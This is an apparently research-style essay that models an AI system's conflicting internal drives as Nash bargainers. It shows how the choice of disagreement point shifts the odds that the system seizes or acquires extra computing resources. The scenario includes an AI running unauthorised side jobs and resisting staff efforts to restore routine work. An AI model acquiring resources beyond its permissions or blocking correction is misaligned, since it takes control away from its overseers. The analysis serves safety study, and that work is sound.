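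The same thing could happen with drives. If the expansive drive has a weight of 0.1 and a baseline of 5, and the careful drive has a weight of 0.9 and a baseline of −16.5, the Nash solution is acquisition, with no chance of the compromise. So a developer could train a system until its careful drive was much stronger than its expansive drive and still see it acquire resources, if the careful drive would do terribly without a deal. This assumes that the drives bargain and that training changes their weights without changing their baselines. The theory of moral uncertainty doesn't directly support either assumption.

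Weights and baselines are also hard to distinguish by observing the system's choices. The test contains b/g₂, so doubling the careful drive's weight has the same effect as halving its gain from acquisition. A researcher who saw the system choose the compromise once could not tell whether the careful drive had a large weight or a high baseline. Observing settlements at several levels of utility could separate the two explanations, because a change in baseline matters less when a drive's gains are already large.

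### When the drives want the same thing

Changing the baseline can reorder two admissible options only if the drives disagree about which is better. Suppose they agree, with options at (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8). With both baselines at zero, the products are 4, 25 and 64. If the expansive drive's baseline rises to 3, the first option drops out and the other two keep their order, with products of 10 and 40.

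In this example, any option that is better for one drive is also better for the other. Moving to a better option raises both drives' gains, and so raises their product, which means no baseline can put (5, 5) ahead of (8, 8). A higher baseline can rule out options, but it rules out (8, 8) only if it also rules out the other two. This holds whenever both drives rank the options in the same order, even if one gains more than the other from moving to a better option.

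The disagreement point can therefore matter even when extra resources would benefit every drive. In the main example, both drives gain from acquisition when their baselines are zero, but they disagree about whether it is better than the modest compromise, so the baseline can affect the choice.

### Baselines far below every option

A disagreement may be so bad that the differences between the four plans look small beside it. Suppose the baselines fall together, the expansive drive's to −tw₁ and the careful drive's to −tw₂. The positive numbers w₁ and w₂ set how fast each falls, and t grows without limit. Each drive's gain from an option is then u + tw, and dividing the Nash product by t²w₁w₂, which is the same for every option, leaves

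1 + (1/t) × (u₁/w₁ + u₂/w₂) + u₁u₂/(t²w₁w₂)

As t grows, the last term shrinks much faster than the middle one. The ranking therefore approaches a ranking by

u₁/w₁ + u₂/w₂

The product becomes a sum in which each drive's utility is divided by how much that drive would lose if bargaining failed. The drive that would lose the most therefore has the least influence. With more drives the sum has more terms, and with unequal weights each term is also multiplied by the drive's weight. The table gives the sums for the four plans.

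| Fall (expansive : careful) | Seize alone | Acquire and share | Compromise | Careful drive's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 | **14** | 13 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 1 : 1 | 14 | **16** | 14 | 11 |
| 3 : 1 | 4.7 | 9.3 | **10** | 9.7 |
| 5 : 1 | 2.8 | 8 | 9.2 | **9.4** |

Nash bargaining can pick any of the four plans, depending only on which drive would lose more from disagreement. If the careful drive would lose twice as much as the expansive drive, the careful drive gets its worst option.

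The units of each drive's utility still don't matter, because changing them rescales the fall too. The option picked depends on how the fall compares with the differences between that drive's own options.

The baselines may have to fall a long way before maximizing the sum gives the Nash solution. In the first row of the table, acquisition remains the Nash solution until the baselines reach −18 and −36. The solution is then a lottery between acquisition and seizing resources alone, until the baselines reach −42 and −84 and it becomes seizing alone. A modeller with moderately bad baselines should calculate the product rather than rely on the sum.

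*Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) argues for giving everyone's moral views a say in a future with artificial general intelligence. In a reply, collected in *All of Derek Shiller's Comments + Replies*, the philosopher Derek Shiller illustrates the effect with two worldviews. One cares about suffering everywhere, in proportion to how much there is. The other has a local focus and is indifferent to immense suffering elsewhere. Shiller compares two options from two baselines.

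| Baseline | Gains from option A | Gains from option B | Products (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 20 / 24 |
| Worst possible outcome | 10,002 and 12 | 10,004 and 8 | 120,024 / 80,032 |

Option B has the larger product when the baseline is the status quo. (If lotteries were available, a one-quarter chance of A and a three-quarters chance of B would do slightly better, with a product of 24.5.) When the baseline is the worst possible outcome, option A wins easily. The worldview that cares about everyone's suffering prefers B by 2 units, but that is now only 0.02 per cent of its gain from A. The local worldview prefers A by 4 units, a third of its gain from A. Because the first worldview rates the worst outcome so low, its preference between A and B has almost no effect on the result.

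Shiller's impression from the project was that Nash bargaining is very sensitive to the choice of default and gives disproportionate bargaining power to anyone happy with the default. The arithmetic above supports both points, though some changes to the default have no effect.

Another problem with deriving the baseline from the worst available option is that an option nobody would choose can determine the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Abdullah, who must choose between grant applications and is torn between two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

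| Application | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it very plausible that Abdullah should choose as though he had never received the migraine application. Suppose each theory's baseline is its worst available score and the theories have equal weight. Without the migraine application, the baselines are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the application lowers the all-species theory's baseline to −50. Cash transfers then win with a product of 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease. The migraine project gets no funding, but including it moves the grant to cash transfers,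 which the all-species theory scores lower than eradicating the disease.

An AI system can take many terrible actions that none of its drives would favour. If its careful drive found those actions much worse than its expansive drive did, a baseline set at the worst available action would leave the careful drive with little influence over ordinary choices. The result would also depend on which terrible actions the modeller listed. To fix this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take each party's worst score only from the options on the Pareto frontier. For the four plans, this gives baselines of 2 and 0, and Nash bargaining picks acquisition, with a product of 48.

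## The status quo and paralysis as disagreement points

If an AI system's drives reach no agreement, the mildest result would be that the system does nothing, which could mean two things. Under the status quo, the system carries on with the work it is already doing, so the system with forty spare hours would start the next routine job in its queue. Under paralysis, the system keeps running but takes no action, so it would use up the paid time without producing anything.

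The two drives would probably value these outcomes differently. Suppose the status quo is worth 3 to the expansive drive and 7 to the careful drive. People assigned the routine job, and it uses only some of the computing time, but the careful drive would still rather return the hours, which it values at 9. Suppose paralysis is worth 1 to the expansive drive and 4 to the careful drive. It harms nobody directly, but it wastes money and leaves the staff without an explanation. These numbers are invented, like the utilities of the four plans.

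### The two calculations

The table shows each drive's gain from each plan, with the expansive drive's gain first.

| Plan | Gains from the status quo (3, 7) | Product | Gains from paralysis (1, 4) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize resources alone | 11 and −7 | Inadmissible | 13 and −4 | Inadmissible |
| Acquire resources and share | 7 and −1 | Inadmissible | 9 and 2 | 18 |
| Modest compromise | 3 and 1 | 3 | 5 and 4 | 20 |
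| Careful drive's own plan | −1 and 2 | Inadmissible | 1 and 5 | 5 |

With the status quo as the disagreement point, the modest compromise is the only plan that leaves neither drive worse off. Acquisition gives the careful drive 6, which is less than the 7 it gets from routine work. A lottery could still include some chance of acquisition, because admissibility depends on each drive's average payoff, but any such lottery yields a smaller product of gains than the compromise. With a one-quarter chance of acquisition, for example, the gains are 4 and 0.5, and the product falls from 3 to 2. The Nash solution is therefore to choose the compromise with probability 1.

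From paralysis, the compromise beats acquisition by only 20 to 18, and a lottery beats both. If q is the chance of acquisition and the compromise has the remaining chance, the product is

(5 + 4q) × (4 − 2q) = 20 + 6q − 8q²

The Nash product is largest, at 21.125, when the probability of acquisition, q, is 0.375. The Nash solution is therefore a lottery with a 62.5 per cent chance of the compromise and a 37.5 per cent chance of acquisition. It gives the drives average utilities of 7.5 and 7.25.

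A system that always took its best single plan would compromise whether the disagreement point was the status quo or paralysis. But if the disagreement point was paralysis, a system that could randomise would have a 37.5 per cent chance of acquiring resources each night. If it faced the same bargain afresh on ten nights, it would have a 99 per cent chance of acquiring resources at least once.

The result for the status quo is also sensitive to the careful drive's baseline. With the expansive drive's baseline at 3, the compromise is certain only if the careful drive's baseline is between 6.5 and 7.25. At 6.25, the careful drive still prefers routine work to acquisition, yet the Nash solution includes a 6.25 per cent chance of acquisition. To rule acquisition out, a modeller would need to know quite precisely how much the careful drive values routine work.

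### How a contented drive blocks change

Using the status quo as the disagreement point favours whichever drive is happier with it. Suppose the careful drive valued routine work at 8.5 instead of 7. The Nash solution would then give the expansive drive an average of 3.5, only half a unit more than it gets with no deal. If the careful drive's baseline rose above 8.75, no plan or lottery would suit both drives, and the system would continue its routine work. The careful drive would then have something close to a veto, which illustrates Shiller's complaint that bargaining favours anyone who is happy with the default. Some designs for systems that accept being switched off deliberately give subagents vetoes.

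The careful drive's veto depends, however, on how the proceeds are shared. If the expansive drive shared more of them, so that acquisition gave the careful drive 8 instead of 6, the expansive drive would gain 7 and the careful drive 1, and acquisition would win outright. The status quo baseline guarantees the careful drive a utility of at least 7 on average, which could come from restraint or from a large enough share of the proceeds.

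A veto can preserve acquisitive behaviour as well as the restraint it preserved earlier. Suppose the system's present work already includes side jobs that earn extra computing time, perhaps because an earlier operator set them up and nobody turned them off. The status quo is then (10, 6), the same as acquiring and sharing. Every other plan or lottery makes one of the drives worse off. The careful drive would gain from switching to the compromise, but the expansive drive would lose 4 units and can block the change.

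### When today's settlement becomes tomorrow's baseline

The status quo changes when the system does, so a system could also reach (10, 6) through its own bargaining. It could not get there from (3, 7), though, if the drives' utilities stay the same and each settlement is a definite plan. Every agreement has to leave the careful drive at least as well off as the last one did, so its utility cannot fall from 7 to 6.

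Lotteries remove this protection. Suppose the drives bargain from paralysis on the first night because the system has no work in progress. The lottery then has a 37.5 per cent chance of selecting acquisition. If it does, and the new side jobs count as the status quo, the second night's baseline is (10, 6) and the system goes on acquiring resources every night. If the lottery selects the compromise instead, the compromise becomes permanent.

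New resources can also make new plans possible. Suppose the extra computing time allowed a larger project worth 13 to the expansive drive and 7 to the careful drive. Both drives would prefer this project to (10, 6), and it would become the next baseline once the system adopted it. If the staff then wanted the system to return to its original routine, the expansive drive would lose 10 units by agreeing.

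In *Explicit and implicit status-quo determination in dynamic bargaining*, Zápal (2012) studied a two-member committee whose default policy can change over time. A chairman proposes a policy, and the other member accepts it or keeps the default. The members want the same policy in some periods, chosen at random, and different policies in others. If today's policy automatically becomes tomorrow's default, they fail to adopt a policy even when they both want it, because adopting it would weaken one of them in a later dispute. Policy soon stops responding to what either of them wants.

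The alternative in Zápal's model is to decide today's policy and tomorrow's default separately, as with laws that expire on a set date. In periods when the members agree, they choose the policy they both want and avoid the gridlock. But the chairman gains power and can push through policies closer to the chairman's own ideal, so neither rule is better in every case.

A developer could apply this idea to an AI system by making every new account and every grant of computing time expire at the end of the night. The next bargain would then start from routine work again. This goes beyond Zápal's model, in which committee members plan ahead, bargain through proposals instead of Nash's rule, and have one member who controls the agenda. Two learned tendencies may do none of this. But expiry dates would help even if the drives did not plan beyond the present night, because they would stop one unlucky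 lottery from setting the baseline for all later ones.

### Training objectives that bargain from the status quo

Some machine learning researchers already use Nash's rule, with the status quo as the disagreement point, to train one network on several tasks. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) proposed this method, called Nash-MTL, in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*. It treats the training objectives as bargainers over changes to the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

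Each task in training has a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters affect that task's error most. The gradients of different tasks often conflict. Nash-MTL treats each task as a player and each possible parameter update, up to a fixed size, as an option. A task's utility is the rate at which the update would reduce its error. The disagreement point is to leave the parameters unchanged, which gives every task a utility of zero.

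Suppose task A improves fastest along the arrow (1, 0), and task B along the arrow (−6, 8), which is ten times as long. Adding the two gives (−5, 8), which makes task A worse because B's arrow is so much longer. Nash's rule ignores the difference in length. With two tasks, it scales both arrows to the same length and adds them, which gives the direction (0.4, 0.8). This direction improves both tasks by the same amount relative to the lengths of their arrows.

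With more tasks, the update is a weighted sum of the arrows, Δ = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …, where the weights satisfy

αᵢ = 1 / (gᵢ · Δ)

Task i gains gᵢ · Δ from the update, so a task that gains little gets a larger weight. Navon and colleagues tested Nash-MTL on ten simulated robot tasks, such as opening a window, and report an average success rate of 91 per cent. A single network trained without a special method for combining gradients reached 49 per cent, and separate networks for each task reached 90 per cent.

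*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2023) added bargaining weights for cases in which one task matters most and the others are there to help it. The program adjusts the weights during training according to how well the main task performs on new data. In the paper, disagreement means that the network keeps its current parameters and training ends, so the status quo and paralysis are the same event. They differ only when a system has ongoing work that it could continue.

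The baseline moves here too, since each update starts from the parameters the last one produced. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) classes Nash-MTL as a "non-conflicting" method, meaning no update goes against any task's gradient. Under the assumptions of Navon and colleagues' proof, every task's error falls at each step, and the parameters approach a point where any further small change would fail to help at least one task, which is enough to rule that change out.

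Whether these vetoes are a problem for language models is an open question. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that strict methods of combining objectives can get stuck in a "conservative stalemate", where every objective could end up better off, but only if one temporarily gets worse. They mainly criticize fixed weighted sums and a gradient method called MGDA, but the argument plausibly extends to Nash-MTL, which also doesn't allow such temporary losses. Their own method allows a loss to one objective if the others gain enough. When they used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to be both helpful and harmless, another language model rated its answers 7.49 on average, compared with 7.03 for a method based on multiple-gradient descent. In a divided AI, the same rule would let other drives override the careful one, at least temporarily.

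In practice, the vetoes may also fail to protect an objective. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine methods of combining objectives, including Nash-MTL, by training language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the methods improved brevity and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nash-MTL and most of the others improved all three. Evidently, a rule that protects every objective in each small step can still let one decline over a full training run. One likely reason is that the program estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, so an update that looks harmless to accuracy may in fact reduce it.

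*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) uses Nash bargaining to merge the specialised parts of a network, called experts, by treating each expert as a player.

Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, changed the disagreement point. They first train each part of a network to reduce only its own error, until changing any one part alone would barely reduce that part's error further. The errors at that point become the baseline, and a second phase of training searches for parameters that lower all of them. This resembles Diffractor's suggestion that the parties' fallbacks should form an equilibrium.

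The second phase allows an error above the baseline but penalizes it. The program replaces each gain in the Nash product with a smooth function that is always positive. With the setting that Foglia and colleagues used, this function turns a gain of 1 into about 1.001 and a loss of 1 into about 0.001, so an objective that does worse than its baseline sharply lowers the product. They report better results than several established methods on a small network that solves an equation from fluid dynamics, but they describe their experiments as limited.

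Nash-MTL shows that the status quo can serve as a workable disagreement point in a system built for it, but this is not evidence that the drives inside a trained model bargain. Engineers wrote the training objectives as formulas whose utilities a program can calculate, and they also chose the bargaining rule and its baseline. The bargaining is over parameters during training, whereas drives would have to bargain over actions once the system was in use. A model trained with Nash-MTL might have no separate drives.

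### Whether paralysis would last

A language model produces text whether or not its tendencies conflict, so paralysis would have to appear as output that makes no progress. Anthropic describes something like this, which it calls "answer thrashing", in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. During training, the model's written reasoning sometimes alternated between two answers. In the published example, the model repeatedly calculated that a triangle's area was 24 square centimetres but kept writing 48.

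The cause was a faulty answer key, which had led training to reward the model for answering 48 when the correct answer was 24. When Anthropic traced the answer 48 through the network, it found that a feature associated with saying "48" was already active while the model was reading the problem. The company concluded that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which then conflicted with its reasoning.

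The example is mixed evidence about paralysis. The conflict produced a long stretch of output without progress, but it ended with a final answer of 48. No compromise was possible, since an answer halfway between the two would have been wrong by either standard. The dispute was also between a memorised answer and a calculation, which is quite different from a dispute between two drives over how to use spare computing time.

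Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems with incorrect labels, but did not see distressed behaviour of this kind in ordinary pilot use. It also ran about 2,400 automated test conversations per model and had another Claude model score them for signs of internal conflict, which it defined as tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5. These scores depend on what shows in the conversation, so they could miss a conflict the model settles without visible signs.

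Other conflicts in language models end in inconsistency. *The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) tested models for akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. Yang asked them simple factual questions and then put pressure on the correct answers, for instance by remarking that many people believe something else. Llama 3.1 8B repeated its correct answer in 99 or 100 per cent of cases when the question was reworded or came after a distraction, but in only 83 to 88 per cent of cases under pressure. Yang calls the benchmark preliminary, and its 132 questions were too easy to reveal much about better models. When models did fail, they changed their answers rather than freezing.

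These observations suggest that paralysis in a language model would usually be temporary. Random choices between words would tend to break an exact tie, and many systems have a time limit. But even a temporary freeze can matter when time is short. Suppose the drives are deadlocked for some of the forty hours, and then the system starts its routine job. If each drive's utility depends on how the hours divide between deadlock and the routine job, the disagreement point lies between paralysis and the status quo.

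| Hours of deadlock | Baseline (expansive / careful) | Chance of acquisition in the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 7 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.5 / 6.25 | 0% |
| 20 | 2 / 5.5 | 12.5% |
| 30 | 1.5 / 4.75 | 25% |
| 40 | 1 / 4 | 37.5% |

The compromise remains certain if the deadlock would last ten hours or less. Each hour beyond ten adds 1.25 percentage points to the chance of acquisition. The two readings of "doing nothing" are therefore the ends of a scale, and a modeller who knew roughly how long a deadlock would last could place the baseline between them.

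Paralysis could also be much worse for the careful drive than a utility of 4. Suppose the system froze halfway through moving the sales records to a new database, leaving both copies unusable. If that lowered the careful drive's baseline to 1.5 or less while the expansive drive's stayed at 1, the Nash solution would be acquisition for certain. The careful drive would be under the most pressure to give way because freezing in the middle of a job causes the kind of damage it most wants to avoid.

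### Refusal as a designed fallback

Developers could shape what happens in a deadlock by training a system to stop cleanly when its drives conflict, leave the records in order and tell someone why it stopped. This kind of refusal is the closest thing to a designed form of paralysis. It serves as the disagreement point only if the careful drive cannot cause it alone.

A clean refusal would probably be worth more to the careful drive than a silent freeze. If refusal were worth 6 to it instead of 4, with the expansive drive still at 1, the Nash solution would be the modest compromise with no chance of acquisition. So improving how the system behaves when its drives fail to agree could improve its behaviour when they do agree, even if they rarely or never fail to.

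If the careful drive valued refusal above 9, however, no plan would satisfy that drive, and the system would refuse whenever the two drives disagreed. Developers have reasons to avoid this. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic writes there that Claude should never see an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice". It warns that such responses can withhold useful information, leave legitimate work undone, and weaken the case that safety and helpfulness are compatible.

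If training of this kind made refusal less attractive to a careful drive, it could unintentionally make acquisition more likely. In the bargaining model, lowering that drive's value for refusal from 4 to 3 would raise the chance of acquisition from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent if nothing else changed. But other things probably would change. Training that discouraged needless refusals might also make routine work or the modest compromise more attractive, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models' behaviour may not always match the document. To find out which effect was larger, researchers would have to compare the system's choices before and after the training, in tasks where refusing was never the best option for either drive.

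## Random dictatorship as the disagreement point

A conflict between drives could also end with one of them getting its way. Under random dictatorship, a lottery picks one drive and the system carries out that drive's favourite plan. The system seizes resources alone if the expansive drive wins, and returns all the hours if the careful drive wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest this as a baseline for moral theories, with each theory's chance of winning equal to the person's credence in it. They call the list of each theory's average utility under the lottery the random dictator point.

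Some people find this baseline natural because it describes what happens without trade. Each party pushes for its favourite act, only one act is possible, and stronger parties succeed more often. A language model could conceivably work this way. Because its choice of words is partly random, an early word might commit it to one plan, which the rest of the output would follow. This mechanism is a guess, but it has testable consequences.

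If each drive has an even chance of being dictator, the expansive drive's expected utility is half of 14 plus half of 2, which is 8. The careful drive's is half of 0 plus half of 9, which is 4.5.

| Plan | Gains from (8, 4.5) | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Seize resources alone | 6 and −4.5 | Inadmissible |
| Acquire resources and share | 2 and 1.5 | 3 |
| Modest compromise | −2 and 3.5 | Inadmissible |
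| Careful drive's own plan | −6 and 4.5 | Inadmissible |

Acquisition is the only admissible plan, and no lottery has a higher product, so the system acquires resources for certain. With the status quo as the baseline, the same drives and utilities led to the compromise for certain. The compromise fails here because it gives the expansive drive 6, less than the 8 it expects from the random draw. Without a deal, the careful drive gets its worst outcome half the time, so it does better by accepting acquisition.

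### How the odds change the settlement

Let q be the expansive drive's chance of winning the draw. The baseline is 2 + 12q for the expansive drive and 9 − 9q for the careful one. The expansive drive accepts the compromise only if q is at most 1/3, and the careful drive accepts it only if q is at least 1/9. Acquisition is admissible only if q is between 1/3 and 2/3.

| Expansive drive's chance of winning | Baseline (expansive / careful) | Nash solution | Utilities (expansive / careful) |
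|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 / 8.1 | 60% compromise, 40% careful drive's plan | 4.4 / 8.4 |
| 20% | 4.4 / 7.2 | Compromise | 6 / 8 |
| 33⅓% | 6 / 6 | 50% acquisition, 50% compromise | 8 / 7 |
| 40% | 6.8 / 5.4 | 75% acquisition, 25% compromise | 9 / 6.5 |
| 50% | 8 / 4.5 | Acquisition | 10 / 6 |
| 66⅔% | 10 / 3 | 75% acquisition, 25% seizing alone | 11 / 4.5 |
| 90% | 12.8 / 0.9 | 22.5% acquisition, 77.5% seizing alone | 13.1 / 1.35 |

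In the middle of the table, between odds of 20 per cent and about 47 per cent, each extra percentage point adds 3.75 points to the chance of acquisition. Above about 56 per cent, the settlement includes some chance that the expansive drive seizes resources and shares nothing.

Researchers could estimate the odds by removing the two middle plans and running the same task many times. With only the two favourites left, the drives have nothing to trade, so the model predicts that the system will follow each favourite as often as its drive wins the draw. If the system seized resources in 33 of 100 such runs, putting the middle plans back should produce acquisition about 49 per cent of the time. But the standard error on the estimated odds is nearly 5 percentage points, which becomes about 18 points in the prediction, so a useful test would need many more runs.

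If the system can randomise, this baseline, unlike the status quo, always gives the drives an admissible option, because the draw is a lottery the system could carry out. If the system could only settle on a single plan, it would compromise for odds between 1/9 and 1/3 and acquire resources for odds between 1/3 and 2/3. For odds below 1/9 or above 2/3, no single plan would suit both drives, and the system would fall back on the draw.

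### What each drive would do alone

The random dictator point depends on what each drive would do with full control, including plans that are not part of the settlement. At even odds, the system never seizes resources alone, but the possibility that it might makes the expansive drive's bargaining position so strong.

Suppose the company adds access controls that make seizing alone impossible. The expansive drive's favourite plan is now to acquire resources and share them, so the disagreement point at even odds becomes (6, 7.5). The Nash solution is then a lottery with an 87.5 per cent chance of the compromise and acquisition otherwise. Removing a plan the system was never going to carry out has reduced the chance of acquisition from 100 per cent to 12.5 per cent. This doesn't violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because that condition assumes the disagreement point stays fixed.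 If the disagreement point were the status quo or paralysis, removing the same plan would change nothing.

If random dictatorship is the right forecast, safeguards against a system's most extreme actions could also restrain its moderate ones. Conversely, new permissions that made seizing alone more attractive to the expansive drive would improve that drive's bargaining position, even if it never used them.

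This baseline depends only on each party's favourite option, so terrible options that no party wants don't affect it. In Abdullah's choice between grant applications, the migraine research distorted the worst-option baseline, but it would not change this one because neither theory ranks it first.

Ties cause a different problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the random dictator point is usually undefined if a theory has two equally good favourites that another theory ranks differently. Suppose a second way of seizing resources was also worth 14 to the expansive drive, but worth 3 rather than 0 to the careful drive. The careful drive's baseline would be 4.5 or 6, depending on which one the expansive drive picked, even though it is indifferent between them. At 4.5, the Nash solution is acquisition for certain, whereas at 6 it includes a one-quarter chance of the compromise.

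### More than two drives

Suppose there are n similar drives, each with the same chance of winning. Each gets V if it wins and nothing if another drive does, so its baseline is V/n. A compromise worth m to every drive is therefore admissible only if

m ≥ V/n

If V is 12, a compromise between two drives must be worth at least 6 to each, but a compromise among ten must be worth only 1.2 to each. Under this baseline, compromise should be easier with many opposed drives than with two, because each drive has a smaller chance of winning the draw.

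The result depends on each drive getting nothing when another wins. Suppose instead that each drive gets half of V when another wins, perhaps because the winner gathers resources that all of them can use. The baseline is then 6.6 with ten drives, and it never falls below 6 however many drives there are. Whether most drives would want the same resources is covered later, in the argument about resource seeking.

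### Counting a drive's strength twice

The model can represent a drive's strength as its odds of winning the draw or as its bargaining weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the two approaches give the same result in one simple case. Suppose two theories disagree about which of two options is better, each theory's baseline is its worse option, and the credences serve as bargaining weights. The Nash solution is then exactly the lottery that random dictatorship gives without bargaining when the credences are the odds.

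With more options, the two methods give different results, and a modeller who uses both may count the same strength twice. Suppose the expansive drive has a strength of 0.3 and the careful drive 0.7.

| How strength enters | Baseline | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Odds only | Random dictatorship (5.6, 6.3) | 37.5% acquisition, 62.5% compromise |
| Weights only | Paralysis (1, 4) | Compromise |
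| Odds and weights | Random dictatorship (5.6, 6.3) | 18.5% acquisition, 81.5% compromise |

Counting the strengths twice halves the chance of acquisition. If the strengths were reversed, it would raise the chance of seizing alone from 32.5 to 41.5 per cent. Double counting always helps the stronger drive here, so it could make a system look safer or more dangerous than the model implies.

It is easy to count the credences twice by using both the random dictator point and credence weights. One online commenter considered two theories with credences of 0.9 and 0.1, whose feasible utilities fill the quarter circle x² + y² ≤ 1. The commenter claimed that bargaining from the random dictator point, (0.9, 0.1), with equal weights leaves the less credible theory with about 0.28, while bargaining from (0, 0) with weights of 9 to 1 leaves it with 0.16. The first figure is nearly right, since the solution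 is about (0.957, 0.289). But the second solution is about (0.949, 0.316), so the less credible theory does slightly better with the weights. The figure of 0.16 fits a calculation that uses both the random dictator point and the 9-to-1 weights, which gives about (0.987, 0.160).

Using both the odds and the weights is legitimate if they measure different things. The odds are each drive's chance of winning when there is no deal. In the alternating-offers model, the weights reflect how patient each drive is while a deal is still possible. A patient drive that usually loses open conflicts would have a high weight and low odds. But if a researcher has only one measure of strength, such as the share of past conflicts each drive won, that measure should set the odds, and the weights should be equal.

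Equal weights again make the solution depend on how drives are counted. If the odds are even and the careful drive is treated as two identical halves, each with a one-quarter chance of winning, the baseline stays the same but the Nash solution changes from certain acquisition to a lottery with a one-in-twelve chance of the compromise. Weights proportional to the odds would prevent this but would count strength twice. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted rule and say the difference is unimportant for their purposes, but for drives it could change the settlement.

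### Fixed shares of a budget

When a resource can be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the draw with fixed shares. A person with 60 per cent credence in one moral theory gives that theory's representative control of 60 per cent of the money. If the representatives make no deal, each spends its share as it likes.

They treat the shares as entitlements, like property in a market. A representative owns its share, so it has no reason to accept a contract that leaves it worse off than spending the share alone. This justifies the baseline regardless of whether its verdicts look attractive. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* also derives the baseline from ownership.

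If the two drives split the forty hours equally, the expansive drive would run side jobs for twenty and the careful drive would return the other twenty. When each drive's utility is proportional to the hours, this split is worth (8, 4.5), the same as the draw. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that under Nash's rule, splitting a charitable budget is then no better or worse than drawing lots for all of it. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin, and they count this against the bargaining approach.

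To a party that dislikes risk, a fixed share of the budget is worth more than an equal chance of controlling all of it. Lloyd imagines a donor with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours fighting climate change for future generations. Under the health theory, a donation's value is the square root of its share of the budget. A guaranteed 36 per cent of the money is then as good as a 60 per cent chance of all of it, because √0.36 = 0.6. This risk aversion weakens the health theory's bargaining position when the baseline is a random dictator, and Lloyd finds that health charities get only half the money. Fixed shares would give them 60 per cent. Lloyd uses the credences both as the odds in the draw and as the bargaining weights. With equal weights, the health charities would get about 48 per cent.

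An expansive drive could be in the same position. Suppose the first few new accounts were the most valuable, so that twenty hours of side jobs gave it more than half the benefit of forty. The equal split might then be worth 10 to it instead of 8. With fixed shares as the baseline, the Nash solution would be an 87.5 per cent chance of acquiring and sharing and a 12.5 per cent chance of seizing alone. With the draw as the baseline, the solution would still be to acquire and share for certain.

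Fixed shares also require each party to control something of its own. Rethink Priorities considers it somewhat odd to model a single person as if each belief could control some of their actions, especially if the beliefs work against each other. The same doubt applies to a trained network, where no drive has its own quota of hours. In a system of separate agents, a developer could give each agent its own computing allowance to fall back on if they made no deal.

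Even then, there might be little to bargain over. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* includes a "Moral Marketplace", in which worldviews spend their own shares of the budget without making deals, and a Nash bargaining method that starts from those shares. The organisation tested both on nine charitable projects, using a parliament that roughly represented the moral views in a 2019 survey of effective altruists. The two methods behaved very similarly, which fits the organisation's report that shares of this kind seldom lead to bargains. By default, the tool also gives projects diminishing returns, which tends to make a share worth more to its owner. If value grew with the square root of spending, for instance, half the budget would produce 71 per cent of the value of the whole, so a worldview with half the budget would gain from a compromise only if it offered more than that.

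### Lottery tickets and votes

Many choices are indivisible, such as whether to refuse a task or open an account. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory's representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the person's credence in the theory. The winner decides, but the representatives can make contracts before the draw. If they make no deal, the outcome is random dictatorship.

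In their example, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals inside and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves some of each. The decision-maker is torn equally between a theory that counts every animal's life as 1 and a theory that counts a canary's life as a quarter of a giraffe's. A draw is worth 15 to the first theory and 7.5 to the second. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the value of blocking neither shaft as 16 and 8, so both representatives agree to it. (They also say that 6 giraffes and 12 canaries would survive, which would make the values 18 and 9 and the deal even better.)

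No such deal is possible if there are only two options and the theories disagree about which is better. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone with 10 per cent credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. Making the push less likely is worse according to one theory and better according to the other, so a 10 per cent chance of pushing remains. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, while another finds it "wildly unattractive".

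Bargaining over several decisions at once can make a deal possible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to spend a million dollars on homeless people or on reducing extinction risk. She is equally torn between two theories, one of which gives most weight to how the money is spent and the other to the killing. If she settles each choice by a coin toss, the expected utility is 0 on both theories. If the theories bargain over both choices together, they can agree that she should spend the money on reducing extinction risk and kill nobody, which has a utility of 9 on each theory. Drives that bargained over a week's tasks together might likewise find compromises that they would miss by bargaining over each task separately.

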